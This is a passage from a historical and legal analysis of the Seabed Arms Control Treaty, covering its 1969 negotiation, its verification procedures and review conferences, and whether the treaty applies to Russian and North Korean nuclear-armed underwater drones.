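The argument resumed under President Richard Nixon. In April 1969, *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense* (Ware, 1969) conveyed the Joint Chiefs' views to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird. The Chiefs said that a treaty was not in the security interest of the United States and had "a potential for grave harm." They worried that the United States might one day need seabed weapons to keep its nuclear forces safe, and said too little was known about the oceans to rule this out, though they did not claim that a treaty would interfere with any existing program. They also repeated Nitze's point about geography and doubted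 that the United States could detect cheating.

The Chiefs nevertheless opposed a right of inspection. The United States had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other country, and the Chiefs believed the Soviets had "little or nothing" there to inspect, so inspection would have exposed American secrets in return for very little. Ware warned Laird that their position reversed the long-held view that every arms control agreement should provide for inspection. The Soviet Union, which had resisted foreign inspectors at home for years, was by then offering to open seabed installations on a reciprocal basis.

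Another argument against a treaty was that a seabed ban might encourage demands for limits on military activity in the water and air above it. This argument appears in an issues paper that Smith forwarded in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*.

The width of the seabed treaty's coastal zone was sensitive because it could affect separate talks on the law of the sea. In those talks, the United States was prepared to accept territorial waters 12 miles wide only in return for guaranteed passage through straits, since wider claims could enclose more than 100 of them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that writing 12 miles into the seabed treaty would concede that width before the United States had secured the guarantee.

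*Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* reports that the Joint Chiefs' staff expected them to lose the argument over whether to have a treaty, so it recommended fighting over four points of wording. The ban should cover only fixed weapons, begin three miles from shore, include no right of inspection, and leave the United States free to put weapons in the coastal bands of other countries. Keeny and Halperin, who wrote the memo for their boss, Nixon's national security adviser Henry Kissinger, thought none of the four was of overriding importance.

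The administration overruled the Chiefs on the treaty itself, but its first draft followed them on all four points. The State Department's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969) told diplomats that the wording protected the option of mobile systems and let allies host weapons in their territorial waters. The diplomats were to confirm the part about allies only if asked.

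### The rival drafts of 1969

On March 18, 1969, the Soviet Union presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would have completely demilitarized the seabed more than 12 miles from shore. The American draft, which followed on May 22, applied beyond three miles but banned only fixed weapons of mass destruction and their launching platforms. American diplomats had rushed to finish it before the session ended because they did not want the Soviet draft to be the only one under discussion.

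The Soviet draft would have outlawed SOSUS, the American network of submarine-detecting microphones. The Soviets knew about the network, as an admiral told Rusk when he asked in 1968. They had little on the seabed themselves, so complete demilitarization would have required them to give up far less than the Americans.

In public the American delegate, Adrian Fisher, gave other reasons, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1969). He said that demilitarizing the seabed was hardly practical because countries had fought in the sea since almost the beginning of history. He defended the three-mile limit as more ambitious because it would extend the ban to about two million more square miles of seabed. This was a fair point in favor of the American draft, but Fisher did not mention the dispute over straits.

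The two governments settled most of their differences that summer and fall. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the American documents describes the multilateral arms talks of these years as "fundamentally U.S.-Soviet dialogues." The seabed talks fit that description because the superpowers wrote the compromise in private, although the other delegations in Geneva commented on both drafts.

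The Soviet Union gave up its demand for complete demilitarization of the seabed. According to the Office of the Historian, the United States accepted a 12-mile limit partly because officials thought that insisting on three miles might slow the law of the sea talks, in which the Soviet Union had just offered to cooperate. In September 1969, the United States sent its NATO allies a reply to the latest Soviet draft and hoped for their approval within days, according to the State Department's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969).

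The word "fixed" also disappeared. Keeny and Halperin had predicted in April that the United States would accept a ban on systems that move along the seabed if the Soviets agreed to leave other military activities alone. The Chiefs had now lost two of their four points but kept the other two, since the treaty allows weapons in an ally's territorial waters and gives no general right to enter an installation.

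The superpowers presented their joint draft on October 7, 1969. The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, said that 12 miles matched the widest contiguous zone (a belt where a state may enforce customs and similar laws) allowed by a 1958 convention on the law of the sea. He added that nearly all coastal states had territorial waters within that limit.

In the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1969), James Leonard, speaking for the United States, explained what the ban would cover. It would prohibit nuclear mines anchored to the bottom and launchers specifically designed for nuclear weapons, even if they could also fire conventional ones. Research stations and commercial equipment would be legal unless designed for such weapons, and a submarine could rest on the bottom without breaking the treaty. Leonard added that the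 draft did not affect peaceful nuclear explosions, the subject that had nearly wrecked the Antarctic conference ten years earlier, though other treaties still restricted them.

### Who may place what at 5, 12 and 20 miles

The general ban in the first paragraph of Article I starts where the coastal zone ends, 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometers) out. The second paragraph extends the ban to the zone itself but exempts the coastal state and the seabed beneath that state's territorial waters. The ban's effect within the zone therefore depends on how wide those waters are.

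The table shows whether the Seabed Treaty, taken alone, allows a government to anchor a capsule containing a nuclear missile off the coast of a country that belongs to the treaty.

| Distance from the coastal baseline | The coastal state | Another party, where territorial waters extend 12 miles | Another party, where territorial waters extend 3 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | Allowed | Allowed, but international law requires the coastal state's consent | Banned, even with consent |
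| 12 miles | Allowed | Allowed, but international law requires the coastal state's consent | Banned, even with consent |
| 20 miles | Banned | Banned | Banned |

A capsule exactly 12 miles out is still inside the zone, because the general ban starts beyond that line. Some countries claimed 200 miles of sea, but such a claim makes no difference to a capsule 20 miles out, because the exceptions apply only within the 12-mile zone. Any of these governments could put microphones or conventional mines at any of these distances without breaking the treaty, although other law might stop them.

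Other agreements close some of the gaps. A coastal state that has renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot place its own nuclear weapons off its coast. Article IX of the Seabed Treaty preserves the obligations of countries in nuclear-free zones, so members of the Latin American zone cannot use the coastal exception either. The third paragraph of Article I also forbids a party from helping any other state, including one outside the treaty, to do what the first paragraph prohibits.

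The 12 miles start at a baseline, which states may draw straight across some bays and inlets rather than along the shore. The treaty does not restrict what they do on the landward side. The Joint Chiefs worried that the Soviet Union would treat the whole Sea of Okhotsk, a large body of water north of Japan, as its own and put missiles there. The State Department had a similar concern about the White Sea in northern Russia. The final text measures the zone by the 1958 convention and international law, but under Article IV the treaty does not support or prejudice anyone's claims, so the dispute over these seas remained unresolved.

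### Objections and the vote

The joint draft went through three revisions before the General Assembly approved it. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that coastal states wanted their rights protected, while smaller states doubted they could detect a violation and some wanted a larger role for the United Nations. The final text lets a state ask another party for help with verification or use UN procedures. It also requires anyone checking a suspicious object to respect coastal states' rights over their continental shelves.

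Another change removed the nuclear states' veto over amendments. Under the joint draft, an amendment could take effect only if every party with nuclear weapons accepted it. The final version, in the text published by NTI, requires a majority of the parties to accept an amendment, which binds only those that accept it.

Governments that had wanted a demilitarized seabed got Article V, which commits the parties to continue negotiating in good faith on further measures to prevent an arms race there. No further seabed treaty has followed. Some non-aligned countries had other priorities, and American officials expected India, Brazil and Sweden to keep pressing for harder agreements, such as a complete ban on nuclear tests, whatever happened on the seabed.

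The General Assembly approved the treaty on December 7, 1970, by 104 votes to two. El Salvador and Peru voted against it, and Ecuador and France abstained. The three Latin American countries claimed 200 miles of sea and probably disliked a treaty based on a 12-mile line, despite the disclaimer in Article IV.

France had earlier suggested that the seabed should be "non-militarized," which went further than the treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction, and it has never joined. China, which did not take its seat at the United Nations until 1971, joined in 1991. The treaty therefore bound only three of the five recognized nuclear powers for its first nineteen years. India joined in 1973, a year before its first nuclear test. Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined.

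### Whether the treaty banned anything that anyone wanted

The argument that the treaty was empty rests largely on American documents. By June 1968 the Pentagon had agreed with the other agencies that a ban would not affect any weapon in its current or projected plans. According to the issues paper that Smith sent to Kissinger in early 1969, missiles on the seabed did not appear to be worth their cost. Even if they became worthwhile, the United States could still place them in thousands of square miles of its own coastal zone. The treaty also allowed submarines to keep carrying missiles.

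The charge is also supported by some of the motives, since Washington chose the subject partly because it was easy. One argument for the treaty in the same paper was that it would give the Geneva committee something suitable to negotiate and reduce the pressure for a complete test ban. Gerard Smith, the new director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote to the White House in March 1969 that the seabed was the only item on the committee's agenda that appeared to be negotiable (Smith).

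Supporters of the treaty answered that it was easy to agree on only because no country had started deploying weapons on the seabed. In 1969 there were no seabed missile crews to disband or factories to close. Fisher told the committee that agreement might be much harder, and perhaps impossible, once countries had begun to deploy seabed weapons. Roshchin made nearly the same argument when he presented the joint draft.

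The Pentagon's later search for missile bases gives this argument some support. By 1980 Soviet missiles were accurate enough to threaten American silos, and plans to move missiles around the western states had met intense local opposition. The Department of Defense looked at Orca again and found that the capsules could last for months, would hardly disturb the public and would do little harm to the environment. The treaty's ban on them was one of only two major drawbacks the review listed.

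The Joint Chiefs had therefore been right that the United States might become more interested in the seabed, but their warning of grave harm was much less convincing. Orca's other major drawback was that testing the missiles would reveal where they were, which could have ruled it out even without a treaty. The Pentagon still had missile submarines at sea, and the first of its new Trident boats was about to begin trials.

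## Observation, consultation and review under the Seabed Treaty

If the United States had built Orca in the 1980s and anchored its capsules beyond the US coastal zone, other countries would have had to use Article III of the Seabed Treaty to find out what the capsules were. Unlike inspectors in Antarctica, they would have had no general right to open one, and the United States could have blocked nearly every step after the first questions.

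### From a suspicious object to the Security Council

Suppose that in 1975 a Canadian survey ship found a row of steel capsules on the floor of the North Atlantic, 300 miles from land, with a Soviet ship tending them. Both countries were parties to the treaty. Under the text published by NTI, the Canadians could stay and watch without permission, as long as they did not interfere. The Soviet Union could not lawfully order them away, but it would not have to explain what it was doing. James Leonard, the American delegate, told the Geneva committee in 1969 that the right to verify did not imply a duty to disclose lawful activities.

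Closer to land, an owner would have more ways to keep observers at a distance. A 1958 convention on the continental shelf lets coastal states declare 500-meter safety zones around installations that exploit the shelf's resources. Leonard thought a cheating government was unlikely to reveal the location of its weapons by declaring such a zone, and that others could keep watching anyway. But a government that hid weapons in a working oil installation would have an ordinary reason to declare one.

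The treaty's right to observe also leaves a gap inside the 12-mile belt. Where a coastal state's territorial waters are narrower than 12 miles, the ban applies to foreign states between those waters and the 12-mile limit, but the right to observe begins only at that limit. A country that suspected a foreign nuclear mine in this strip, say eight miles offshore, would have to rely on the general freedom of the high seas to investigate.

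If the Canadians still had reasonable doubts after watching the capsules, the two governments would have to consult. Moscow could not lawfully refuse to talk, but it could simply deny the allegation, because Article III sets no deadline and does not require the suspected state to produce evidence. Other parties in the region and any party that asked could join the talks.

If the doubts persisted, Canada would have to notify all the other parties. The Soviet Union could not prevent this, and a cheating government would probably dislike it more than any other step, since an accusation sent to dozens of governments would soon become public. The two sides would then have to cooperate on any further checks they could agree on, which might include an inspection. The Soviet Union could refuse to agree, or offer something less, such as a visit in six months or a look at one capsule of its own choosing.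 Canada would have to report to the other parties after any agreed checks, but it would have nothing to report if the Soviet Union agreed to none.

If nobody could tell who owned the capsules, Canada would instead have to notify the parties in the region and make inquiries there and elsewhere. If the Soviet Union admitted owning them, the two governments would consult as before, and Moscow could again refuse an inspection. If no owner came forward, Canada could inspect the capsules after inviting others to take part. An owner with something to hide would therefore have to choose between claiming the object and risking that someone would open it. A country outside the treaty, such as France, has no duty to answer such inquiries.

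A party that still has serious doubts can take the matter to the UN Security Council, which "may take action in accordance with the Charter." In this example, the Soviet Union could veto any sanctions or any order to admit inspectors. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The Soviet Union could not veto placing the matter on the council's agenda, because that is a procedural decision, so Canada could at least get a public hearing. In 1972, when the treaty took effect, the five acknowledged nuclear powers were also the council's five permanent members, so every country then likely to put nuclear weapons on the seabed could block enforcement against itself.

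### Why the treaty has no right of entry

The Soviet offer to open seabed installations to inspection was modeled on the Outer Space Treaty, which has a similar rule for bases on the Moon. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Americans answered that no country claimed any part of the Moon, while many countries claimed parts of the seabed and were already active there. They also thought inspecting for weapons of every kind would be almost impossible.

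Leonard gave the committee more practical objections. He said that entering an installation in deep water would be difficult, dangerous and expensive, and that the pressure could destroy it and kill people. He distinguished entry from going close to an installation, which any country could do under the freedom of the high seas. He also thought entry was unnecessary, because the shape and operation of a nuclear base large enough to matter would show what it was for. Such a base would also need sophisticated equipment, unusual engineering and a highly visible support effort. The United States argued that nobody would find it worthwhile to break the treaty for just one or two weapons.

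The physical danger was real, and the argument about visibility is convincing for a field of missiles but weaker for nuclear mines, which would need much less construction. India's delegate, Husain, asked how anyone could know what an installation contained if a nuclear power could keep it closed and say nothing about it. Leonard's argument assumed that the builder would not disguise the installation.

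Leonard did not mention the Joint Chiefs' fear of exposing American secrets. The Soviet Union had much less to expose, so it risked little by making its offer, which it dropped in the joint draft.

### What Canada, Brazil and others asked for

The joint draft the superpowers presented in October 1969 provided for observation and consultation, and allowed a party to ask another for help. It did not mention the Security Council and had no provision for review conferences. George Ignatieff, the Canadian delegate, complained that the "right to verify" was open to several interpretations, some not very reassuring, and introduced a detailed alternative.

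Under the Canadian proposal, a state that was still worried after consultation would give notice that it intended to inspect. If the owner did not cooperate, the state could go to the Security Council, with access to the installation as a last resort. Countries without deep-sea equipment could ask the UN Secretary-General to arrange help. Anyone planning to check an object on a country's continental shelf would have to notify that country first.

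The Netherlands supported an explicit right to go to the Security Council, and Italy wanted international machinery to check compliance. Leonard thought handing verification to the United Nations would be a mistake and saw no need for special procedures to protect coastal states. Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, accepted the reference to the Security Council but objected to the cost of an international inspectorate. Its delegate pointed out that the Antarctic Treaty did not have one. That treaty does, however, give national inspectors a right of entry.

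Canada and its supporters got much of the procedure they wanted. The final treaty added notice to all parties, a role for countries in the region, references to the Security Council and UN procedures, and a review conference after five years. It also named inspection as a possible further step. Canada did not get access as a last resort or a specific role for the Secretary-General.

A country without submersibles could ask another party for help, but no party had a duty to provide it. Few countries had the equipment, so a government that suspected one superpower would often have had to ask the other, which would have had its own reasons for helping or refusing. The United Nations was not a practical alternative because it had no deep-sea survey fleet.

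In September 1969 Brazil proposed a way to settle disputes about what an installation was for, who was responsible for it, and whether observers had interfered with it. The Brazilian government thought such rules would make inspection easier for many countries to accept, but the treaty did not include them. If the Soviet Union had accused the Canadian survey ship of interference, no court or arbitrator would have had the power under the treaty to decide who was right.

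### Whether anyone has used Article III

Histories of the treaty by NTI and FAS describe the verification procedure but mention no case of consultation, inspection or referral to the Security Council. The early steps could have been taken without being recorded, since a navy can watch a site secretly and diplomats can raise a doubt in private. But a notice to every party or a case before the Security Council would be hard to overlook, so probably no government has taken a complaint beyond private talks.

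The parties have reported no violations. According to SIPRI, their 1977 review conference noted that states had observed the treaty's provisions. But the treaty has no inspectors and requires no declarations, so the conference had no independent findings. No party is required to search the area the ban covers, which is roughly two-thirds of the Earth's surface.

The American and Soviet navies watched each other closely for their own purposes, and each government would have gained from exposing a violation by the other, unless that would have revealed how it knew. Their silence is fairly good evidence that neither built a large missile base on the ocean floor, because building one would have taken surface ships months. It is much weaker evidence that neither placed a handful of mines or a single capsule there.

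There is even less evidence of compliance after 1989, because the parties have not met since then to make even a joint statement on it. The only evidence from then until the end of 2025 is that no formal complaint is known.

### The 1977 conference and the missing information

Article VII of the Seabed Treaty required a conference in Geneva five years after the treaty took effect. The parties had to review whether states were fulfilling the treaty's purposes and provisions, take account of "any relevant technological developments," and decide by majority whether and when to meet again.

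Forty-two countries attended the Seabed Treaty's first review conference from June 20 to July 1, 1977. According to FAS, they concluded that the treaty had proved effective in its first five years. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists among the conference documents a Japanese paper on verification procedures and 14 documents with proposals for the final text, including a complete draft from seven countries.

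The parties had little information about technology. The Dutch delegate was disappointed that the conference had received none, and found it hard to believe there was nothing to report, since this would mean nobody was using the seabed for military purposes. Romania's delegate pointed to the enormous sums countries were spending on deep-sea research, and said the treaty failed to specify how other parties would learn the results.

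The conference recommended that the Geneva disarmament committee set up a special committee to follow new technology. SIPRI called its results "meagre" and thought the treaty had very little significance for arms limitation. The proposed committee would have been a modest improvement, but six years later delegates were still asking for the same information.

### The 1983 conference and Sweden's warnings

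The parties had planned to meet again in 1982, but the second conference took place from September 12 to 23, 1983, according to UNODA's *Second review conference of the parties to the sea-bed treaty* (1983). The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain told the conference that no technological development had affected the treaty. Several other delegations did not accept this.

Sweden gave the most specific reply. Its delegate said that better satellites and long-range precision weapons were giving navies more reason to hide equipment under water. Countries could supply submarines from bases on the seabed, or put missiles on offshore oil platforms. The oil industry was also developing ocean-floor chambers with a normal atmosphere inside, which could have military uses. Remote-controlled vehicles might one day carry weapons that would lie on the seabed long before anyone activated them.

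Another Swedish example showed a weakness in Article III. A country could build a watertight chamber full of missiles inside its own territorial waters, then tow it out in a crisis and lower it to the seabed. The treaty would allow the construction, and other parties would have no right under Article III to observe it. The violation would begin only when the chamber reached the bottom beyond 12 miles. By then, a procedure that starts with consultations would probably be too slow to help.

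The depositaries may have been right that no country had put a forbidden weapon on the seabed. Sweden was asking what countries would soon be able to do, which is the more useful question for a treaty meant to keep weapons from arriving. New technology could also help observers. By the mid-1980s, sonar could map a strip of seabed several kilometers wide in one pass, and ships could tow high-resolution instruments close to the bottom.

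The final declaration invited the UN Secretary-General to collect information on new technology and publish it in the UN's disarmament yearbook, but only from "officially available sources." That limit excluded most of what the parties wanted to know, because it concerned secret naval projects.

The conference also had to deal with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which had opened for signature in December 1982. Colombia called the Seabed Treaty's references to the 1958 rules obsolete and proposed adding to the preamble that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction was the "common heritage of mankind." The conference only took note of the new convention and affirmed that it did not affect anyone's rights or duties under the treaty. Greece wanted a special committee to study how the two agreements related to each other before the next conference. The parties again called the treaty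 effective and left its text unchanged.

### A proposal to use the law-of-the-sea tribunal

The new convention created institutions that could have filled some of the gaps in Article III. A study from the mid-1980s, now in an archive at Dalhousie University in Canada, proposed giving the planned International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea power to settle verification disputes under the Seabed Treaty. This would have revived Brazil's 1969 idea, with the advantage that a court would already exist.

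The study also suggested dividing verification by location. Coastal states would remain responsible for the seabed under their own territorial waters. Regional bodies set up under agreements on nuclear-free zones would check the continental shelf. The International Seabed Authority, which the convention created to regulate mining, would check the deep ocean beyond national jurisdiction. It would need sonar, cameras and inspectors to oversee mining anyway, so using them to look for weapons as well would cost less than a separate system.

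The plan would have been hard to carry out. The convention lets the Authority inspect only mining installations, and lets states exempt military activities from compulsory dispute settlement. Governments would have had to amend both the convention and the Seabed Treaty, and the superpowers had opposed international verification from the beginning. The United States had also refused to sign the convention. The study described the new roles for the Authority and the tribunal as long-term ideas, and suggested that the third conference begin with clearer boundaries and regular UN surveys of deep-sea technology.

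That conference met in September 1989, five years before the convention took effect, so neither the tribunal nor the Authority yet existed.

### The 1989 conference and the end of regular reviews

The third conference confirmed the results of the first two, according to FAS, so it too endorsed the treaty as effective. UNODA lists two proposals for its final declaration, from Sweden and Turkey, compared with nine in 1983 and 14 in 1977. Greece and Peru also submitted declarations. The drop in proposals probably reflects fading interest, although the delegates may have settled more of the wording in private.

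The parties agreed to hold the next conference no earlier than 1996 but set no date. According to NTI and FAS's *The Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the committee that had negotiated the treaty, informally discussed further measures for the seabed in 1992 and saw no need for another review. UNODA lists no conference after 1989.

Neither NTI nor FAS explains the decision, but the timing suggests a reason. The Soviet Union had broken up at the end of 1991, and an arms race on the ocean floor must have seemed very unlikely. Three conferences had also reached much the same conclusion. But Article VII leaves the decision about another meeting to the parties attending a review conference, and the Conference on Disarmament is a separate body with fewer members. Its view did not prevent the parties from meeting, but they had no fixed date, and apparently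 no government cared enough to press for one.

One unsettled legal question is where the treaty's coastal zone begins around island nations such as Indonesia. The treaty still measures the zone by the 1958 rules, which did not provide for baselines drawn around a nation's outermost islands. The 1982 convention allows such baselines, and if the zone starts from them, a large area of seabed between the islands falls outside the ban. The treaty's reference to the 1958 rules supports the reading that it does not start there. A review conference could have recorded which reading the parties accept.

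The 1982 convention also gave coastal states wider rights over installations on their continental shelves, which can extend 350 miles or more from shore. It does not expressly forbid foreign ships from observing those installations, but according to the Dalhousie study, coastal states were unlikely to tolerate this. The parties have never agreed on what an observer may do there.

The parties have not jointly examined undersea technology since 1989, although remote-controlled vehicles have since become ordinary equipment for oil companies and navies. Any party can still begin the Article III procedure on its own. But a government that only suspects a violation, and does not want to make a formal accusation, has no regular meeting at which to raise it. The parties had no such meeting in 2026, when an allegation emerged that Russia was planning to station missiles on the seabed.

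## Nuclear-armed underwater drones and the meaning of "emplace"

Russia and North Korea are developing large underwater drones to carry nuclear warheads to an enemy's coast. The Seabed Treaty bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, but its negotiators were mostly thinking of mines, capsules and launchers that would stay in place. A drone can descend to the bottom, rest there and leave. Whether this would break the treaty depends on the meaning of "emplace," which the treaty does not define.

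### Russia's Poseidon

The Russian drone is called Poseidon, or Kanyon, the Pentagon's name for it. It became public in November 2015, when two Russian television channels showed a chart of the weapon, apparently by accident. The chart described an explosion near an enemy's coast that would cause "extensive zones of radioactive contamination," according to The Strategist's *Russian nuclear torpedoes* (2015). Some analysts suspected a propaganda trick. *Poseidon* (Lemmer, 2022) explains that most experts now think the weapon is real because Russia has built the special submarines and port facilities needed to test it.

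In March 2018, President Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon as an answer to American missile defenses, which cannot stop a weapon that travels underwater. That July, the Defense Ministry said the drone would also attack aircraft carrier groups. On October 29, 2025, Putin announced that a Poseidon had separated from its carrier submarine in a test (Barton and Plunkett, 2025, *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems*).

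The figures for Poseidon's size and power are mostly outside estimates. Lemmer puts it at about 25 meters long and up to 2 meters wide. A small nuclear reactor gives it practically unlimited range, and it can probably dive to 1,000 meters and reach 70 knots, or about 130 kilometers an hour. Lemmer thinks a warhead of two megatons is likely, more than a hundred times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Pedrozo (2023), in *Nuclear Torpedo Drones and Their Legality in War*, gives a maximum of 100 megatons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, say only that the yield is rumored to be large, possibly several megatons. The estimates differ by up to a factor of fifty, which limits their usefulness, but a warhead of any of these yields would be enough to destroy a port.

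Poseidon is too big for ordinary submarines. The *Belgorod*, which the Russian navy received in July 2022, can reportedly carry six. The *Khabarovsk*, launched on November 1, 2025, can reportedly also carry six but still had to go through sea trials. A third boat, the *Orenburg*, is due by 2027, and there may be a fourth. Russian media have reported a plan for 30 drones on four submarines, although four boats with six each would hold only 24.

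Underwater trials of Poseidon began in December 2018. The *Belgorod*'s crew apparently abandoned a test in November 2022, and the submarine reportedly launched a mock-up two months later. Kristensen and colleagues did not believe Poseidon was operational as of March 2026, five months after the test Putin announced. The navy is due to receive it in 2027.

Poseidon is a slow way to destroy cities. A land-based missile takes about 40 minutes to reach the United States from Russia. At 70 knots, Poseidon would need almost two and a half days to travel 4,000 nautical miles, and longer if it slowed down to make less noise. Some analysts therefore call it a third-strike weapon, meaning one that would arrive after the main nuclear exchange was over.

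Lemmer asks whether Poseidon is a very large torpedo that leaves its submarine and heads for a city chosen in advance, or a vehicle that could roam the oceans for months waiting for an order. Nobody outside Russia seems to know. There are also rumors of a version, sometimes called Skif, that would wait on the seabed. It would not need a submarine, which an enemy could track and sink before launch, but special ships would have to place and recover it. The *Akademik Aleksandrov*, which entered service in 2020, is one candidate for this work. Such a drone would differ from the missiles in fixed seabed containers that, according to 2026 reports, Russia was planning.

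### North Korea's Haeil

North Korea's drone is called Haeil, the Korean word for tsunami. In March 2023 state media announced its first test, saying the drone had cruised for more than 59 hours before a test warhead exploded underwater. They also said it could destroy ships and ports with a radioactive tsunami. South Korea's military thought the claims were probably exaggerated. North Korea showed a drone of this type at a parade in Pyongyang that July.

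Pedrozo, a law professor at the US Naval War College, estimates that the drone on parade was about 52 feet (16 meters) long, with a range of 540 nautical miles and an average speed of 4.6 knots. It could reach ports in South Korea and Japan, though traveling its full range would take nearly five days. It probably runs on diesel engines and batteries, and what look like air filters suggest it comes up to take in air through a snorkel. North Korea has no submarine large enough to carry it, so it would have to be launched from shore, a floating platform or a converted ship.

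Pedrozo puts the Haeil's working depth at no more than 300 feet, or about 90 meters. Most of the Yellow Sea, between Korea and China, is shallow enough for a Haeil to lie on the bottom, but most of the Sea of Japan is far too deep. Lying still also saves power, which matters more for a drone that runs on batteries than for one with a reactor.

North Korea is not a party to the Seabed Treaty, according to SIPRI's list for January 2023. The treaty therefore does not stop North Korea from leaving a nuclear-armed Haeil on the floor of the Yellow Sea or require it to answer questions about one. Russia is a party, and parties may not help any other country put nuclear weapons on the seabed beyond the coastal zone, so Russia could not lawfully give North Korea technical help with such a deployment.

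### What the negotiators said about submarines and crawlers

The parties to the treaty "undertake not to emplant or emplace" nuclear weapons on or under the ocean floor beyond the coastal zone, according to the text of Article I published by NTI. The article also covers launching installations and other facilities specifically designed for such weapons. To emplant something is to fix it into the ground, and to emplace it is to put it in position. Article I does not mention submarines, torpedoes or vehicles, or set a minimum time that a weapon must stay in place for the ban to apply.

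James Leonard, the American delegate, presented the joint draft in October 1969. According to the record of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, he argued that submarines should be exempt because the treaty dealt with uses of the seabed. Submarines, and any vehicles that could navigate in the water above the seabed, "should be viewed in the same way as any other ships." A submarine would therefore be lawful even if it was "either anchored to, or resting on, the sea-bed."

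His Soviet colleague, Alexei Roshchin, did not mention submarines that day. The Soviet Union also had missile submarines, so it had no obvious reason to object to Leonard's explanation.

Leonard's statement left out machines that could move only along the seabed. The American press had reported on barges that would carry nuclear weapons along the ocean floor, and "Turtle," one of the designs General Wheeler described in 1968, was to crawl on the bottom. On October 21, 1969, the British delegate, Lord Chalfont, asked both superpowers whether the draft covered these "creepy-crawlies," which he defined as vehicles that could navigate only when in contact with the seabed. Brazil's delegate also asked about movable containers and vehicles.

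The United States took the view that the treaty banned crawling vehicles armed with weapons of mass destruction. The evidence for this is a House of Lords question recorded in Hansard (1977), asked just after that year's review conference opened. The questioner wanted Britain to ask the Soviet Union to accept the American view publicly, which suggests that the Soviet Union had not yet done so. The British government did not say whether it would ask, but replied that, as far as it knew, nobody had challenged the American view.

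The United States therefore regarded a nuclear-armed vehicle that could swim as similar to a ship, and one that could only crawl along the seabed as unlawful. The Soviet position is less certain. There is no known Soviet statement about crawlers, but the Soviet Union had helped write the treaty and apparently left the American explanations unchallenged for years, which is some evidence that it agreed.

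Under the usual rules of treaty interpretation, set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers start with the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They can use the negotiating record to confirm that meaning or resolve an ambiguity. Leonard's statements are useful because "emplace" is ambiguous, but they do not bind the parties as the treaty's text does. He was also answering questions about the machines of 1969, when nobody had a nuclear-powered drone.

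### Moving, resting, waiting and docked drones

Suppose a party to the treaty deploys a nuclear-armed drone that always stays more than 12 miles from any coast. Leonard's explanation suggests a narrow reading of Article I, under which the drone is lawful as long as it can move through the water under its own power. On a broader reading, a nuclear weapon that waits on the seabed is emplaced there, even if it can later leave.

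| What the drone is doing | Narrow reading | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| Traveling through the water | Lawful | Lawful |
| Resting on the bottom for an hour | Lawful | Lawful |
| Waiting on the bottom for months for a signal | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Sitting in a fixed seabed dock | Unlawful | Unlawful |

A drone traveling through the water is not on the seabed, so Article I does not apply to it. The Strategist suggests that an even wider interpretation is possible, because Poseidon would explode near land and the seabed instead of against a ship. This stretches the wording too far, since it would be odd to say that a government that sends a weapon to blow up a harbor has emplaced the weapon there.

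The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea may apply to a moving drone. It requires submarines and "other underwater vehicles" to travel on the surface and show their flag in another country's territorial waters. According to The Strategist, it is unclear whether this rule covers vehicles without a crew. Its wording, however, is broad enough to include them.

Pedrozo argues that both drones are probably unlawful weapons wherever they are, because their owners would use them to create radioactive waves to destroy coastal cities. A 1977 convention bans using environmental modification as a weapon, and a protocol added to the Geneva Conventions that year bans methods of war that cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to nature. Russia and North Korea are parties to both. The argument depends on how the drones would be used and whether they could produce such a wave. Lemmer notes that a warhead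 would probably destroy less if it exploded underwater than in the air.

Resting on the seabed for an hour is probably lawful too. A drone might stop to let a ship pass overhead or to correct a fault, and few people would describe that as putting a weapon in position. If contact with the seabed alone were enough to break the treaty, a missile submarine would break it whenever it settled on the bottom, a result Leonard ruled out.

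The fixed dock is the clearest violation. A dock built to hold Poseidons is a facility specifically designed for storing or using nuclear weapons, so it would be unlawful even before the first drone arrived. It would be unlawful even though the drone can move on its own. The ban would still apply if the dock also worked for conventional drones, as Leonard had made clear.

A general-purpose dock is a harder case. An oil company might build one for its survey vehicles, and a navy might later put a nuclear-armed drone in it. The dock would probably have been lawful when built, since it was not specifically designed for nuclear weapons. The navy would still break the treaty by parking a nuclear weapon there, at least if it meant the weapon to stay. A dock big enough for a 25-meter drone would also be hard to explain as survey equipment.

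Russia could lawfully build a dock for Poseidon within 12 miles of its own coast, where the treaty's ban does not apply to the coastal state. The drone has practically unlimited range, so it could still reach the United States from there. Poseidon therefore needs a dock in the open ocean less than a short-range weapon would.

### The argument over a drone that waits for months

The Strategist concluded in 2015 that the treaty did not seem to ban weapons like Poseidon, because they travel through the water and do not sit on the seabed. This is right about Poseidon as Russia has publicly tested it, launched from a submarine. The article added that a drone that crawled or rested on the seafloor would fall more clearly within the treaty. Leonard's explanation supports that view for crawlers but counts against it for a drone that rests on the seafloor and can then swim.

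The narrow reading is simple to apply because an engineer can establish whether a machine can swim. A reading based on time would be harder to apply, since nobody can say exactly how many days on the bottom turn a rest into an emplacement. The negotiating record also supports the narrow reading. Leonard referred to vehicles in general, not only crewed ones, and set no limit on how long submarines could stay on the bottom. A government could reasonably have relied on that explanation when it joined the treaty. The naval powers would probably not have accepted a treaty that made them record how long each submarine spent there.

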